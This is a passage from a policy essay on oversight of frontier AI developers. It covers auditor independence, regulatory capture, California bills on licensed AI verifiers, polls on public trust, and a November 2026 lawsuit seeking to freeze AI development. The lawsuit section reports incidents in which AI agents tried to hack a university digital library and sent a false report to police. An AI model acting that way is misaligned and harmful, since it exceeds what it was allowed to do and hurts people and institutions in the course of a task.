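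The confirmed ties would worry an accountant, though they don't show that METR has ever softened a finding. American law bars auditors from having a financial interest in their clients and makes them rotate the partner in charge. After Arthur Andersen's failure at Enron, Congress also gave a public board the power to inspect and punish audit firms. AI evaluators work under no such rules. If Accenture really earns $200 million a year from Anthropic, it has a stronger motive to please the company than any friendship gives METR.

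There is good evidence that changing who hires the auditor helps. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. A public agency could assign AI evaluators the same way, though it would have far fewer to choose from.

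### Could the companies capture a public regulator?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. If that happened with AI, a law setting the pace of development would turn the companies' preferences into legal duties. But it is easy to claim that a rule serves the industry, since almost any rule helps somebody. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), want critics to show that a rule departs from the public interest and that the industry deliberately caused that departure.

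California's SB 1047 comes close to meeting that standard. In July 2024 Anthropic asked the bill's author to limit the state's power to act before harm occurred. Legislators then removed most of the state's power to sue a developer over poor safety practices before a catastrophe, though the attorney general could still seek an order against a dangerous activity. Enforcement after the event is useless against human extinction, so the change weakened the bill where it mattered most. Anthropic argued in good faith that officials didn't yet know which practices to require. It judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

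A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, having already published the kind of safety framework that the law requires. Karpf complains that the company calls for regulation only when it gains an advantage. A company gives up little by backing a law that requires what it already does, so its support is weak evidence of public spirit. Support for a rule that would hurt the company is better evidence. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is such a rule, because it would bind Anthropic whenever the company advanced the frontier, but Anthropic has not yet backed a bill that contains it.

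The companies spend heavily on politics, but they don't all want the same thing. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. Rivals this openly opposed will find it hard to capture a regulator together. They are more likely to agree on low penalties, limits on liability and exemption from state laws, so legislators should be most suspicious of clauses that grant these.

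A regulator could also depend on the companies for knowledge, as the FAA depended on Boeing. The ordinary federal pay scale has a maximum just under $200,000, about half of what Karpf has seen Anthropic offer for entry-level jobs. Congress could allow higher salaries, as it has for some financial regulators, and make officials wait a year or two before joining a company they had overseen.

Governments are also customers of AI companies. The American Conservative predicts that as the US armed forces and civilian agencies come to rely on these companies, the government will avoid setbacks for them, until they are "too big to fail". An agency deciding whether to halt a training run at OpenAI might hear objections from the Pentagon.

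Secrecy would make all of this harder to notice. American freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets, so a regulator might publish less about a model than METR does. Governments can also keep their interpretation of a law secret on national security grounds. From 2006 a secret court accepted the government's view that the Patriot Act allowed it to collect the phone records of almost all Americans. The public could read the statute but learned of this interpretation only from a leak in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the programme was unlawful. If a law on the pace of AI development had classified thresholds, the government could likewise exceed its authority without the public knowing.

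The government might also exempt itself. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If an American law had a similar exception, private developers would have to wait 90 days while a military project carried on, and the state would end up with the most capable models and the fewest checks. Congress could reduce that danger by applying the wait to government projects too and giving a court and members of both parties access to the classified parts. These dangers are good reasons to distrust a president acting by decree, but they are no reason to prefer private control, because companies also have secrets and political ambitions.

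### Private verifiers with a state licence

California legislators have proposed putting private evaluators under public control. SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have created licensed private bodies to certify AI models. In an early version it worked like this:

1. A private body submitted a plan for testing models and reducing their risks to the state's attorney general.
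2. If the attorney general approved, the body could certify developers that followed the plan.
3. A certified developer gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage that its model caused.
4. The body reported every year, and the attorney general could revoke its licence if it lost its independence or its methods fell out of date.

The licence answers Karpf's main objection to invited evaluators, because a public official could shut down a body that had become too friendly with the companies it evaluates. The legal defence is harder to justify. It would encourage companies to seek certification, but an injured person could lose a good claim because a private certifier had made a mistake. TheZvi reports that Amodei has since opposed this kind of trade.

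Several licensed bodies might also compete for customers by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take their mortgage securities to whichever rating agency promised the best grade. California could avoid this by assigning verifiers to companies itself, as Duflo and colleagues did in Gujarat.

AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had a smaller aim. It would have required AI auditors to enrol in a public register, set rules on conflicts of interest, and let people report an auditor's misconduct to the state. Enrolment is weaker than a licence, since nobody has to approve the auditor's methods first. But the state would know who the auditors were, and people could raise questions with it like the one about Accenture's fees. Neither bill became law in the year it was introduced, and neither set a limit on the pace of development, although a verifier of this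 kind could check compliance with one.

### Whom the public trusts

In polls, public rules for AI get more support than the people who would write them. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if development slowed, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. The share who chose rules matches the 80 percent that Lawfare cites, while only 9 percent chose speed. When asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72 percent picked independent experts, more than picked the government or the companies.

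Many Americans evidently want the government to regulate AI but doubt that it can do so well. In August 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and found that 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Yet 58 percent worried that regulation wouldn't go far enough, while 21 percent worried that it would go too far.

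The wording of a poll question greatly affects how much distrust people express. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, reported in 2023 that 82 percent of about 1,000 voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. A question about executives regulating themselves invites more distrust than one about companies behaving responsibly.

Pew also asked people in 25 countries in 2025, including about 28,000 adults outside the United States, whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the European Union, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. A law from Congress setting the pace of AI development would therefore start with little trust abroad, where people bear the same risk and have no vote on the law. All these polls predate the break-ins of 2026, and none included a question about who should set the pace.

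### The lawsuit to stop development

People who distrust both the companies and the government can still go to court. Four American nonprofits did so on 12 November 2026, when they sued five AI developers in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites several incidents besides the Hugging Face attack. In one, an AI agent tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, and in another an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A California law bars the companies from arguing in their defense that the agents acted on their own.

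*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want an immediate order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current model. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, thinks the freeze should end only when developers can control their systems and ordinary Americans have "a say and a stake in its future" (Common Dreams, *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*).

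Such an order would be stricter than anything Amodei proposes. If it froze each company at its own level, Meta could never catch up with Anthropic, and developers outside the lawsuit could overtake them all.

The court may dismiss the case before then if it finds that the plaintiffs lack standing to sue. Since 2004 a private plaintiff under California's unfair competition law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. The state's supreme court relaxed this for organisations in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), which let a doctors' group sue because it had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The nonprofits could argue that they have diverted staff to deal with dangerous AI. That is easier than proving an imminent injury in federal court, which may be one reason they chose a state court.

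A judge could still decline to hear the case. California courts sometimes refuse to apply the unfair competition law when a decision would require them to settle complex economic policy, which they regard as work for a legislature or an agency. The pace of AI development is a very clear example of such policy. No ruling had been reported by early December, three weeks after the filing. If the judge leaves the question to legislators, the plaintiffs will have no rule on pace to enforce, because neither California nor the federal government has one.
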